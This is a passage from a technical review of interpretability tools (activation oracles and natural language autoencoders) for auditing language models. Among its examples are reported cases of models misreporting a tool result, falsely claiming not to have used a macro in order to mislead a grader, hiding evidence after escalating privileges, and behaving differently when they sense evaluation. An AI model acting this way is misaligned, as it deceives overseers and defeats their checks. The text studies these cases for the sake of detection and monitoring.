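In July 2026, Bersia and Gaintseva found the opposite effect with activation oracles. They trained oracles on the usual mixture of questions, but with activations from copies of Qwen3-8B that each concealed one of five words. They expected an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy to become a specialist in that copy. For copies trained only on the word game, in its friendlier version where the model gives hints freely, they compared three kinds of oracle:

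| Oracle trained on activations from | How often it named the secret word |
|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

Training the oracle on any fine-tuned copy made it worse, but training it on a copy with the same secret made it much worse, so it was especially likely to miss the one word an auditor of that copy would be looking for. When the copies had learned to refuse requests for the word, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

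The blind spot is in the oracle, not in the copy it examines. Bersia and Gaintseva trained a copy with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", and measured the probability that each oracle gave to each word while the copy was giving hints. The oracle for the original model gave "leaf" 6.0% and "moon" 32.0%. The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave them 1.1% and 23.9%, and the one trained on the "moon" copy gave them 6.9% and 14.3%. For each of these last two oracles, the probability fell proportionally more for the word it had trained on.

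Information about the secret word does reach the oracle, since a linear probe on the oracle's activations could still identify the word far more often than chance, even though the oracle did not say it. Undoing the trained weight changes in a group of the oracle's middle layers raised the probability of the right word by a factor of 1.5 to 3, so the training caused at least part of the failure. Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the exact mechanism. One plausible explanation is that a word present in every training activation doesn't help the oracle answer any of its training questions, so the oracle learns to ignore it.

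The oracle's confidence does not reveal the failure either. On activations from the "leaf" copy as it gave hints, the oracle for the original model gave its top answer an average probability of 80% and "leaf" 63%, while the oracle trained on that copy gave its top answer 86% and "leaf" 28%. An auditor who picked the more confident oracle would therefore pick the wrong one.

The study covers one model and five words, so the effect may not be equally strong elsewhere. Blasi Núñez and colleagues' gains don't contradict this result, because they rewarded the NLA for naming secrets, whereas Bersia and Gaintseva's training data didn't include the answers. An auditor rarely knows the right answer for the copy under examination, so training a decoder on that copy's activations alone looks riskier than keeping the original. At the least, it makes sense to keep both decoders and compare their answers.

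### How much depends on the way the test models were made

Unlike a released model, most of the copies in these studies come from narrow fine-tuning, which concentrates on a single behaviour. Minder and colleagues, who developed the Activation Difference Lens, found that such training leaves strong traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text, and that the traces weaken when other data is mixed in. Karvonen and colleagues therefore made ordinary chat 90% of the training data for their secret-word and gender models.

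Where the secret word appeared in the NLA study suggests the same problem. The difference vectors revealed the word within a system prompt that only tells the model to be a helpful assistant, before anybody had mentioned a game. This means an auditor doesn't need to guess the right question, but it probably also means that the fine-tuning made the word slightly active everywhere. If a model had learned to behave differently only after a rare trigger, its activations on a general system prompt might contain no sign of that behavior.

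Success rates for the same kind of test also vary widely. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time in Bersia and Gaintseva's experiment and 21% of the time in Karvonen and colleagues'. The first experiment used copies of Qwen3-8B trained only on the word game, and took activations from the copies' replies, often while they were hinting at the word. The second used copies of Gemma 2 9B trained mostly on chat, and took activations from prompts. The difference in training data or in the source of the activations could matter, but the experiments were not designed to test either.

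Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, isolated the effect of the method used to make "model organisms", which are models deliberately altered for testing. They built 61 of them from two open models with about one billion parameters each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military conversations.

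For each quirk, they used seven training methods. Three added the quirk to a finished model by training it on example conversations, on documents that mention the quirk indirectly, or on pairs of better and worse answers. Three more were the same except that half of the data was unrelated. The seventh, meant to be more realistic, repeated one stage of OLMo's original training with a small part of the data altered to encourage the quirk. This was possible because OLMo's developers have published all their training data.

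A stronger quirk is easier to detect, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the versions showed the quirk about equally often. Nearly all were within six percentage points of the version made by the realistic method. The researchers then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on prompts unrelated to the quirk. A language model that had not been told about the quirk read the oracles' answers and tried to identify it.

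In most cases, the easiest version of a quirk to detect was substantially easier than the hardest, although the models behaved alike. No training method consistently produced the easiest versions across quirks, models and tools, but the realistic method often produced the hardest. Quirks were even harder to detect in another 96 models made by distillation, which here means training a clean model on conversations written by another model that already had the quirk.

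These models are very small and their quirks are harmless, so the study doesn't show how often an oracle would find a dangerous goal in a large model. Its strength is that it varies the training method while keeping the behaviour and the explained model nearly constant, and the results of the same oracle method change with the training. A high score on one kind of test model is therefore weak evidence about models made in another way. Likewise, an oracle may find nothing in a released model because that model was trained in the way that made the test models hardest to read.

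## Is the decoder reading the activation or guessing?

When an oracle names the word that a fine-tuned model is hiding, the answer can't have come from the prompt, which doesn't contain the word. Most correct explanations are weaker evidence that the decoder is reading the activation. It can often get the right answer from the source text, its own knowledge or the wording of the question, and the explanation looks the same in every case.

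Suppose a model reads "My flat looks out on the Seine". A researcher injects the activation for the last token and asks the decoder where the user lives, and the decoder answers "France". Perhaps the explained model had already worked out the user's country and the decoder found it in the activation. But the decoder could have reached the same answer in other ways:

| Route to the answer | In the example | Control |
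|---|---|---|
| Text inversion | The decoder recovers the word "Seine" and reasons from it | Give the text and the question to a model that receives no activation |
| The decoder's own knowledge | The decoder knows that the Seine flows through France, whether or not the explained model does | Ask about facts that only one of the two models knows |
| Cues in the question | The researcher asked "Does the user live in France?" and the decoder agreed | Ask the same question without an activation, or when the right answer is no |

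Text inversion does involve reading the activation, but it tells the researcher only what was already in the text. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, access to the activations can help a tool that already sees the transcript only on claims that the transcript leaves open. Many tests of decoders use claims that the transcript settles.

### Answering from the text alone

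*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* checked one such test, the fact-retrieval tasks from the Patchscopes paper. It used six of the tasks, such as naming a country's currency, with Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. Each model explained its own activations, once with Patchscopes and once with a decoder trained on the LatentQA data. For comparison, an input-only baseline gave the same model the source text and the question as an ordinary prompt, with no activation. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens.

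| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Decoder trained on LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Text and question only | 64% | 68% |

Patchscopes did worst even though it had one attempt for every possible injection layer. The trained decoder did better than the baseline on some tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport (84% against 76% for Llama), and worse on others, such as a food's country of origin (45% against 58%). The 20-token limit also put the baseline at a disadvantage, because a model that answers an ordinary prompt often starts with a long preamble and can be cut off before the answer, whereas LatentQA training teaches a decoder to answer briefly.

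The trained decoder never saw the text, so some of its 64% score must come from the activations. But the activations may have supplied only the name of the country or the athlete. A benchmark that a model can pass by reading the text can't show whether a decoder conveys anything else.

To find out whether activations hold enough of the text to answer the questions, the researchers trained a separate model, the inverter, on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct the source text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. When the inverter received the activations for every token, Llama averaged 64%, the same as with the original text.

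Reconstruction from a single activation was much less accurate, but it led to the right answer about 31% of the time with the better of two inverters. Patchscopes reached 38% with its many attempts, but only about 10% when limited to one source layer and one injection layer. The researchers conclude that inversion is always more accurate under such matched conditions, but their figures contain exceptions. With layer 15 alone, the LatentQA decoder named the athlete's sport 83% of the time, compared with 76% for inversion.

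These experiments show that text inversion could explain the scores, but not that the decoders reconstruct the text before answering.

### Facts that only one model knows

A stricter test needs facts that the explained model has learned and that can't come from the prompt or the decoder. The same researchers built such a test, PersonaQA, from invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They fine-tuned the explained model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then injected its activations for questions about them into a decoder that had not learned the facts.

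The dataset has three versions. In the original, a person's attributes fit the stereotypes that go with the name. In the shuffled version, the researchers redistributed the attributes at random, and in the fantasy version, both the people and the attributes are made up. These are the average scores over the six attributes for Llama:

| Method | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and question only | 15% | 1% | 0% |
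| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| Decoder trained on LatentQA | 33% | 4% | 0% |

The trained decoder named the right country 72% of the time on the original version but 3% of the time on the shuffled version. It had apparently read the person's name in the activations and supplied the country that usually goes with such a name. Its answers about the shuffled model matched the original attributes more often than they matched the attributes that model had learned. Most of the 12% for Patchscopes comes from sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers and many attempts make a lucky guess likely.

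A separate check confirmed that the explained model had learned the fantasy facts, so the zero scores can't be due to the model not knowing them. The researchers then taught the decoder the same kind of facts, using 200 invented people and at most ten possible answers for each attribute. On 40 held-out people, the LatentQA decoder now averaged 24% and Patchscopes 35%.

In the reverse test, the decoder knew the facts and the explained model had never seen them. The average scores were 27% and 37%. Some of this is luck, because there were at most ten possible answers and a decoder that knows the options would get at least 10% by guessing. But the scores were no lower when the explained model knew nothing about the people, so they are not evidence of what it knew.

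PersonaQA may also understate what decoders can do. A linear probe trained on the explained model's activations averaged only 25% on the same held-out people, about the same as the LatentQA decoder. A model that reads a person's name doesn't need to recall that person's favourite drink at every token. If the drink isn't in the activation, no decoder can report it, so a low score partly reflects information missing from the activations.

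The LatentQA data are also a narrow basis for training a decoder. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles, trained on more varied data, recovered biographical facts that fine-tuning had put into a model and that the input text didn't mention. Their results on secret words are further evidence, because an oracle couldn't learn from its general knowledge or the prompt that a particular copy of the model is hiding the word "moon". So decoders can convey privileged information, but it is unclear how often they do so on the ordinary models and questions that auditors care about.

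### Oracles applied to ordinary reasoning

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* examines this question, mainly with the released oracle for Qwen3-32B. It asks the oracle about Qwen's reasoning on mathematics, physics and logic problems instead of using specially fine-tuned test models, because such models can be unrealistic.

A Claude Opus model judged 49.4% of the answers too vague to be useful. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of most arithmetic. Other answers were specific but wrong. While Qwen worked out how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan, the researchers asked the oracle whether Qwen was missing any information. The oracle's answer was that Qwen lacked "the number of fish caught on the first day".

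The question is leading, and the oracle seems to have invented a detail to support a yes answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own oracles also invented details to fit leading questions, which made their hallucinations harder to interpret than an NLA's.

Several of the experiments remove the clues that nearby text could give. In one, the researchers gave Qwen two versions of each of 25 problems, one complete and one missing a key fact. For example, the complete version of one problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gives only its floor area. They then picked 54 neutral phrases from Qwen's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", and asked the oracle about the activations for those phrases.

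| What Qwen read | Oracle said information was missing |
|---|---|
| Complete problem, with Qwen's own reasoning | 59% |
| Incomplete problem, with Qwen's own reasoning | 78% |
| Incomplete problem, with the phrase copied from the complete case | 57% |

The last row has the same phrase as the first row, but the context before it is different and Qwen is confused. An oracle that detected the confusion should have answered differently, but this one gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases and never identified what was missing. Its answers apparently followed the words of the phrase. The activations for such bland phrases may contain little about the confusion, in which case a better decoder would have failed too.

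The other tests of this kind also went badly:

- For arithmetic problems that Qwen had to answer without reasoning aloud, the oracle predicted numbers such as 10 and 12 again and again, whether the right answer was 138 or −8369. The researchers did not check whether the right number was among its next most likely answers.
- For opinion questions where a hint about the user's view reliably changed Qwen's answer, the oracle separated the swayed answers from the others with an AUROC of only 0.60. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers measured it on its own training data, so that figure is probably too high.

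They also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, at about 2,300 points where the reason wasn't obvious from the preceding words. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed the answers that a language model could also give from the text alone, about 5% remained.

For 15 of the oracle's successes, the researchers then changed the earlier reasoning to contain a different problem but kept the words at the probed position the same. The oracle changed its answer correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the probed words. In one, Qwen had checked 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the researchers replaced this with a check of the last digit. The oracle's answer changed from algebraic identities to digits, but the phrase "units digit" came right before the probed words.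 The oracle never saw the text, so it was reading the activation, but the information it got from the activation was probably the preceding words.

A test on censored topics shows that an oracle can answer correctly without any activations. Qwen refuses to discuss some subjects that are sensitive in China, or gives false answers about them, although it has learned the facts. The researchers asked the oracle whether Qwen was hiding something about three such subjects, with three checks for each. The oracle detected the censorship in five of the nine checks when it was given activations and in seven when it was given none. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation detected it in five. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen, so it has learned the same facts, and its training seems to have weakened the tendency to withhold them. Its answers are therefore not good evidence that the activations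 revealed hidden information.

The oracle did convey extra information in a few places. When the researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to Qwen's activations, the oracle wrote of "the mysteries of the sea" before a reader could notice any change in Qwen's replies. It was also better than a language model given the same few tokens at predicting the tokens that came before them, a task close to what it had trained on. Its lead of 66% to 47% on multiple-choice questions about Qwen's reasoning is much weaker evidence, because there were only 15 questions and the lead amounts to three of them.

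These results come from one family of models and the first generation of open oracles, and several of the tests are very small. The researchers remain optimistic about the approach and suggest training oracles on models' reasoning and teaching them to admit uncertainty. Bauer and colleagues follow the first suggestion in their improved oracles.

### Reasoning in a single forward pass

A model can do some of its reasoning before it writes anything, in the single pass through its layers that produces the next token. An auditor can't read this reasoning in the model's output, so revealing it is an obvious use for a decoder. Researchers tested the released NLAs for this use on about 900 school competition math problems, which Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B had to answer immediately. They used the NLAs to explain the last activation before each answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether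 the explanations showed a method, intermediate values and a coherent route to the answer.

The explanations sometimes contained plausible fragments. For the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5), the explanation of Gemma's activation gave the formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer 2. But most explanations mixed relevant and irrelevant methods and numbers, and few formed a coherent line of reasoning. When the model's answer was wrong, only about 3% of explanations gave even an ambiguous hint of the mistake, and 2 of 763 gave a fairly clear one.

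One of those two cases shows why even an impressive explanation needs a control. The problem was to find the least n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma answered 561. The explanation described the model as looking for a pseudoprime, a composite number that passes a test for primes, and included a reference to Carmichael numbers, a class of pseudoprimes whose smallest member is 561.

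The NLA may have recovered the problem and the likely answer from the activation and made up a plausible story to connect them, even though its explanation seems to reveal exactly where Gemma went wrong. Opus 4.7 easily guessed the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer, without seeing the explanation. When asked to make up an explanation from that information alone, Gemma also mentioned Carmichael numbers in 3 of 10 attempts.

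Gemma solved only 15% of the problems and Llama 18%, which limits how much reasoning there was to find. The NLA for Qwen also reconstructed these activations poorly, doing better than a constant guess on only ten of the 39 easier problems that Qwen solved. Distribution shift may be part of the reason, because the prompts consisted of ten worked examples followed by five copies of the problem, which is very different from the web text and chats that the NLAs were trained on.

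### Which claims in an NLA explanation tend to be true

An NLA is given no question that could hint at an answer, but it still makes false claims. To look for patterns in them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on web-like text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted every claim it could check against the text, judged whether the claim was true and recorded how specific it was. Haiku was generally reliable but made occasional errors.

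Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about its details. For a passage about Korean historical records, a thematic claim might be that the text concerns the Joseon dynasty, while a detailed claim might name a king or quote a sentence supposedly from the passage. Most false claims about details were still related to the subject. For example, one explanation named a historical source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned.

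They next deleted one claim at a time from an explanation and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a claim that isn't based on the activation should make little difference. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim on the right subject worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one.

Results for individual texts are much noisier than the averages, so this is a poor way to check any particular claim. Still, the ranking of the false claims suggests why an NLA makes them, since a wrong detail on the right subject can still improve the reconstruction.

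Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims about the final token were also more likely to be true if they recurred in the explanations of the previous nine. They therefore read NLA explanations for themes and give more weight to details that appear at several tokens.

Repetition can only expose errors that vary from one token to the next. A decoder with a default answer will repeat it, as the Qwen oracle did with the numbers 10 and 12. Neighbouring activations also share much of their content, so a decoder can misread all of them in the same way.

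A larger limitation is that this analysis covers only claims about the source text, which a judge can check. Nobody knows whether themes are also more reliable than details when an explanation describes what the model believes or intends. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could draw its own inferences from an activation and describe something that isn't in it. They suspect this happens less than with a model that reads the whole conversation, because a verbalizer has only one activation to work from.

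### Identifying an activation without describing it

An explanation can be specific to its activation and still be wrong about it. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests only the first of these properties, and an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) measures the gap between the two. It uses the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The NLA's reconstructor acts as the judge. For a candidate explanation c of an activation h, its score is

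s(c) = cos(ĥ(c), h)

where ĥ(c) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from c.

For each of 40 conversations, the explanation of its activation was compared with explanations from eight other conversations. The right explanation won all 320 comparisons, so every explanation identified its activation on this test.

The next test compared each explanation with false versions of itself. A language model changed one claim, for example from "trademark" compliance to "copyright" compliance, and left 96 to 98% of the words unchanged. A second model checked whether the meaning had changed and confirmed this for only 48% of the edits. On the 35 conversations with confirmed edits, the original beat the false version 60.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes 50%, the rate for guessing.

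Angles explain most of this. The reconstruction normally misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one word turns the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, and almost at a right angle to the direction in which it was already wrong. For small angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The false claim therefore adds about 0.06 degrees, which matches the measured average. An explanation of a different conversation adds 23.86 degrees. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim true adds 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim, so the reconstructor was far more sensitive to wording than to whether the claims were true.

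The scores may carry a weak signal about truth, since false claims gave 60.2%, while six kinds of word swaps that didn't deliberately falsify anything gave between 48.0% and 50.9%. A private code between the verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't seem to explain the poor result. When another model paraphrased the explanations, the reconstruction typically moved by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation. That model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B, though, so it was closely related to both halves of the NLA.

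The experiment assumes the NLA's explanation is true, which is doubtful because such explanations contain many false claims. If the NLA was already wrong about trademarks, the experiment compared two false statements. The score of 60.2% shows how little a single false claim affects the reconstructor's output, and doesn't measure how well a person would do. The reconstructor's output determines the training reward, so a penalty of 0.06 degrees does little to train the verbalizer to get the detail right. The sample is also small, with one released NLA and one token position per conversation.

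The same distinction applies to claims about a model's state of mind. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, the NLA explanations for Opus 4.6 tended to mention tests less often, which suggests that they follow something real in the activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that the same pattern would appear if the activations recorded only artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. The explanations would then pick out the right activations but mislabel their content as a belief.

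*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes a change to the training. Alongside reconstruction, the NLA would have to score a true account c₀ above every false rival c₁, …, c_K by some margin γ. A standard loss for this is

max(0, γ − s(c₀) + max s(c_k))

where the second maximum runs over the rivals. With invented numbers, if γ is 0.10, the true account scores 0.93 and the best rival 0.92, the loss is 0.09. It reaches zero once the true account leads by 0.10. Unlike the reconstruction loss, this one grows when a false claim does nearly as well as a true one. Nobody has yet trained an NLA this way.

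Like Bazzani and Mossing's reward for true claims, the proposal needs labels for claims about the model's own state, which no judge can supply. One suggested solution is for researchers to cause that state themselves, by leaving a transcript unchanged and adding a known direction to the model's activations, such as one for a particular personality. Someone who reads only the transcript could then identify the state no better than chance, so any decoder that does better must be using the activation. But a steered activation may be unlike any in the decoder's training data, so researchers would first have to check that distribution shift wasn't causing the decoder's failures.

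## How can an explanation be checked before anyone relies on it?

Researchers can check an explanation indirectly by testing what should follow if it is right. For example, they can see whether changing what it describes changes the model's behaviour, or whether other evidence agrees with it. Each test can support some claims in an explanation but leaves others open.

### Editing the explanation and steering the model

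An NLA allows a causal test that most verbalisation methods don't, because its reconstructor turns any text into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit one idea in an explanation z to get a new version z′, reconstruct an activation from each, and take the difference:

Δ = ĥ(z′) − ĥ(z)

They then run the explained model again and add the difference at the token and layer that the explanation came from:

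h ← h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. If the model uses the edited idea, its output should change accordingly.

The researchers first tried this on a rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually finishes the couplet with "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme before starting the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation, and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

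The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, whose NLA covered the layer where earlier work had located the planning. An edit may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong layer.

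A successful edit doesn't show that the model had a plan, because the edited text contained the word "mouse" and the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. The second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a scoring rule that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the rule, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

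Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took explanations at the last character of the scoring rule and changed "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations and added the average at that token. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. The edit mentioned neither odd numbers nor any particular answer, so this is better evidence that the explanation described something the model used in choosing. But the behaviour depends heavily on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

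A random vector is also a weak control, as the case in which Gemma answered 561 shows. Researchers edited the explanation in that case to describe the real problem and steered with the difference, and Gemma then gave the right answer. They tried the same procedure on 65 problems that looked suitable for it. A problem's own edit corrected the answer in 11 cases, and an edit from another problem chosen at random corrected it in 10. Because edits from other problems worked almost as often, the success with 561 is weak evidence that the explanation had found the mistake.

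Even with good controls, the test covers only the edited idea. It also can't fully establish that the idea was present before the edit, since steering can introduce an idea as well as alter one.

### Looking for evidence that doesn't come from the decoder

In the most convincing cases, an explanation leads researchers to something they can verify without it. The clearest example is the explanations of Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, which suggested that the user's first language was Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggests that the explanations weren't only reflecting that word.

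They then counted mentions of languages in the explanations for five transcripts where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations named the right language well before the model wrote in it, and mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A decoder that named foreign languages at random would not produce this pattern.

The faulty training examples found later, which pair translated prompts with untranslated responses, are stronger evidence because they exist regardless of what the NLA wrote. Their existence doesn't prove that they caused the switching. Showing that would require retraining the model without them and checking whether the switching stops.

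In a second case, Opus 4.6 gave a false report. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The system prompt said tool outputs were hidden from the user but told the model to report results accurately. Opus answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the explanations, it had worked out 491 beforehand and used that instead of the tool's result.

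Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model was still processing the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it used both its own result and the tool's, but relied more on its own.

The graph supports the explanations' account of the arithmetic, but it doesn't test their references to deception. Those references appeared at the token where the model gave the misreported answer and at no earlier token, so the researchers think the model noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Their only evidence for this interpretation comes from the NLA.

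Many findings about a model's motives are similarly hard to check. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script claiming that it hadn't. The NLA explanations described this line as a way to mislead a grader. In another investigation that Bazzani and Mossing report, an early version of the same model gained higher privileges on a system and then removed the evidence, which the explanations described as avoiding detection. Anyone can verify that the model used the macro and removed the evidence. But a person reading the transcripts would probably guess the same motives, and a decoder that recovered enough of the context might have guessed them too.

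Bazzani and Mossing built a test in which the model's claim is at least known to be false. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. A judge model then checked the explanations for signs that Qwen knew the result was invented, such as "mock license records". The scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use them to compare NLAs. They found that averaging activations over more of the invented passage made the explanations more likely to reveal the invention, until the average also included text outside the passage.

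If labels exist, a probe can check individual claims in an explanation. Dingeto added small linear predictors to the explained model's training to keep chosen content easy to read from its activations. On Pythia-160M, a separate probe then distinguished the decoder's true claims from its false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the added predictors. He also let an adversary rewrite explanations so that they were false but still reconstructed well. This removed about 87% of the reconstruction score's usual penalty for false explanations, yet the probe still identified the false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Without the added predictors, it did no better than chance. The method protects only content that a developer chose beforehand, and it was tested on a tiny model.

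### Changing what the model should believe

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in real use. Counting how often models mention being tested is not enough to measure this awareness. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%).

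To measure awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 doesn't mention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and generated an explanation for each token. They counted a transcript as aware if a grader model judged that any of the 50 explanations described the situation as a test. "This is a safety evaluation context" counts, but "careful evaluation of multiple sources" doesn't, because it only describes the task. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader model on 97%.

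Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction.

| What they changed | What happened to measured awareness | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests; 4% of internal coding sessions | Test prompts have a recognisable format |
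| Steering towards or away from the idea of being tested | Rose or fell as expected on all six tests | The NLA may be describing the added vector |
| Rewriting prompts to look more realistic | Equal or lower on all eleven tests, though several differences were within noise | Rewriting also removes the wording of a benchmark |

On seven of the ten tests above 5%, the model's written output never mentioned a test. The 4% for coding sessions comes from two of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Anthropic reports 26% for problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

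For the second comparison, the researchers subtracted activations for a neutral prompt from those for a prompt that said the model was being tested. They added the difference at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of a typical activation's length. The third comparison used rewritten prompts. In one, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted to identify it.

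The three manipulations have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more persuasive than any one result. But none of them rules out Šekrst and Geld's alternative explanation, that the activations record only that something looks like a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also caution that the measure isn't calibrated: a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Counting a transcript if any of 50 explanations qualifies is an arbitrary choice, and a little arithmetic shows how much it matters. If a proportion p of explanations would qualify, and the tokens are independent, the chance of flagging the transcript is

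1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when p is 0.1% and about 40% when p is 1%. A small difference between explanations becomes a large difference between transcripts, and sampling 200 tokens instead of 50 would raise every score.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a simulated scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer, the NLA measure showed less awareness than the model's own words did. This was partly because the 50 tokens came from responses several thousand tokens long, and partly because even the explanations for tokens next to the model's statement didn't mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend the measure only for comparing tests or conditions.

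A direct check needs a model that visibly shows when it believes it is being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about AI models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluation in its reasoning but kept the symbol. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of answers on every benchmark tested. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the prompt stated that the model was being evaluated.

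They built several tools on the original Qwen model and used them to predict, from activations recorded before the symbol, whether it would appear. These are the median AUROCs across four benchmarks, each for the best version of the tool at the best position:

| Tool | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best of ten linear probes | 0.661 |
| Best of 22 readings of the Jacobian lens | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |
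| Same model with the oracle's training switched off, best of 18 readings | 0.580 |

None of the tools was reliable, although the model mostly reacts to obvious cues such as exam-style questions. Picking the best version after seeing the results also makes the scores higher than they would be in practice. Distribution shift may have contributed to the failure, because the tools had to work on a fine-tuned copy of the model. The activations also may not yet have contained the information. The study did not include NLAs, so nobody has shown that they would do better on this test.

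### How confident is the decoder?

An auditor who can't verify an answer may still want to know how likely it is to be right. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to estimate this probability. It tested each method on 6,000 questions per oracle in the secret-word game, where the right answer is always known. The four oracles were for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters.

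They judged the confidence scores in two ways. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities. It sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. An auditor needs both measures. If an oracle is right 22% of the time and always reports 22% confidence, its ECE is 0, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

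| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of 20 listed words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the answer the oracle wrote | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
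| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. Scoring listed words means computing the probability the oracle gives each candidate and comparing them. It improved the answers as well as the confidence scores. In free text, almost every wrong answer named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote a generic word such as "secret" or "password", or nothing at all. On those questions, scoring the candidates found the right word in a third to a half of cases. So the oracles often had information that their written answers did not contain, and generic words were taking probability away from the right one.

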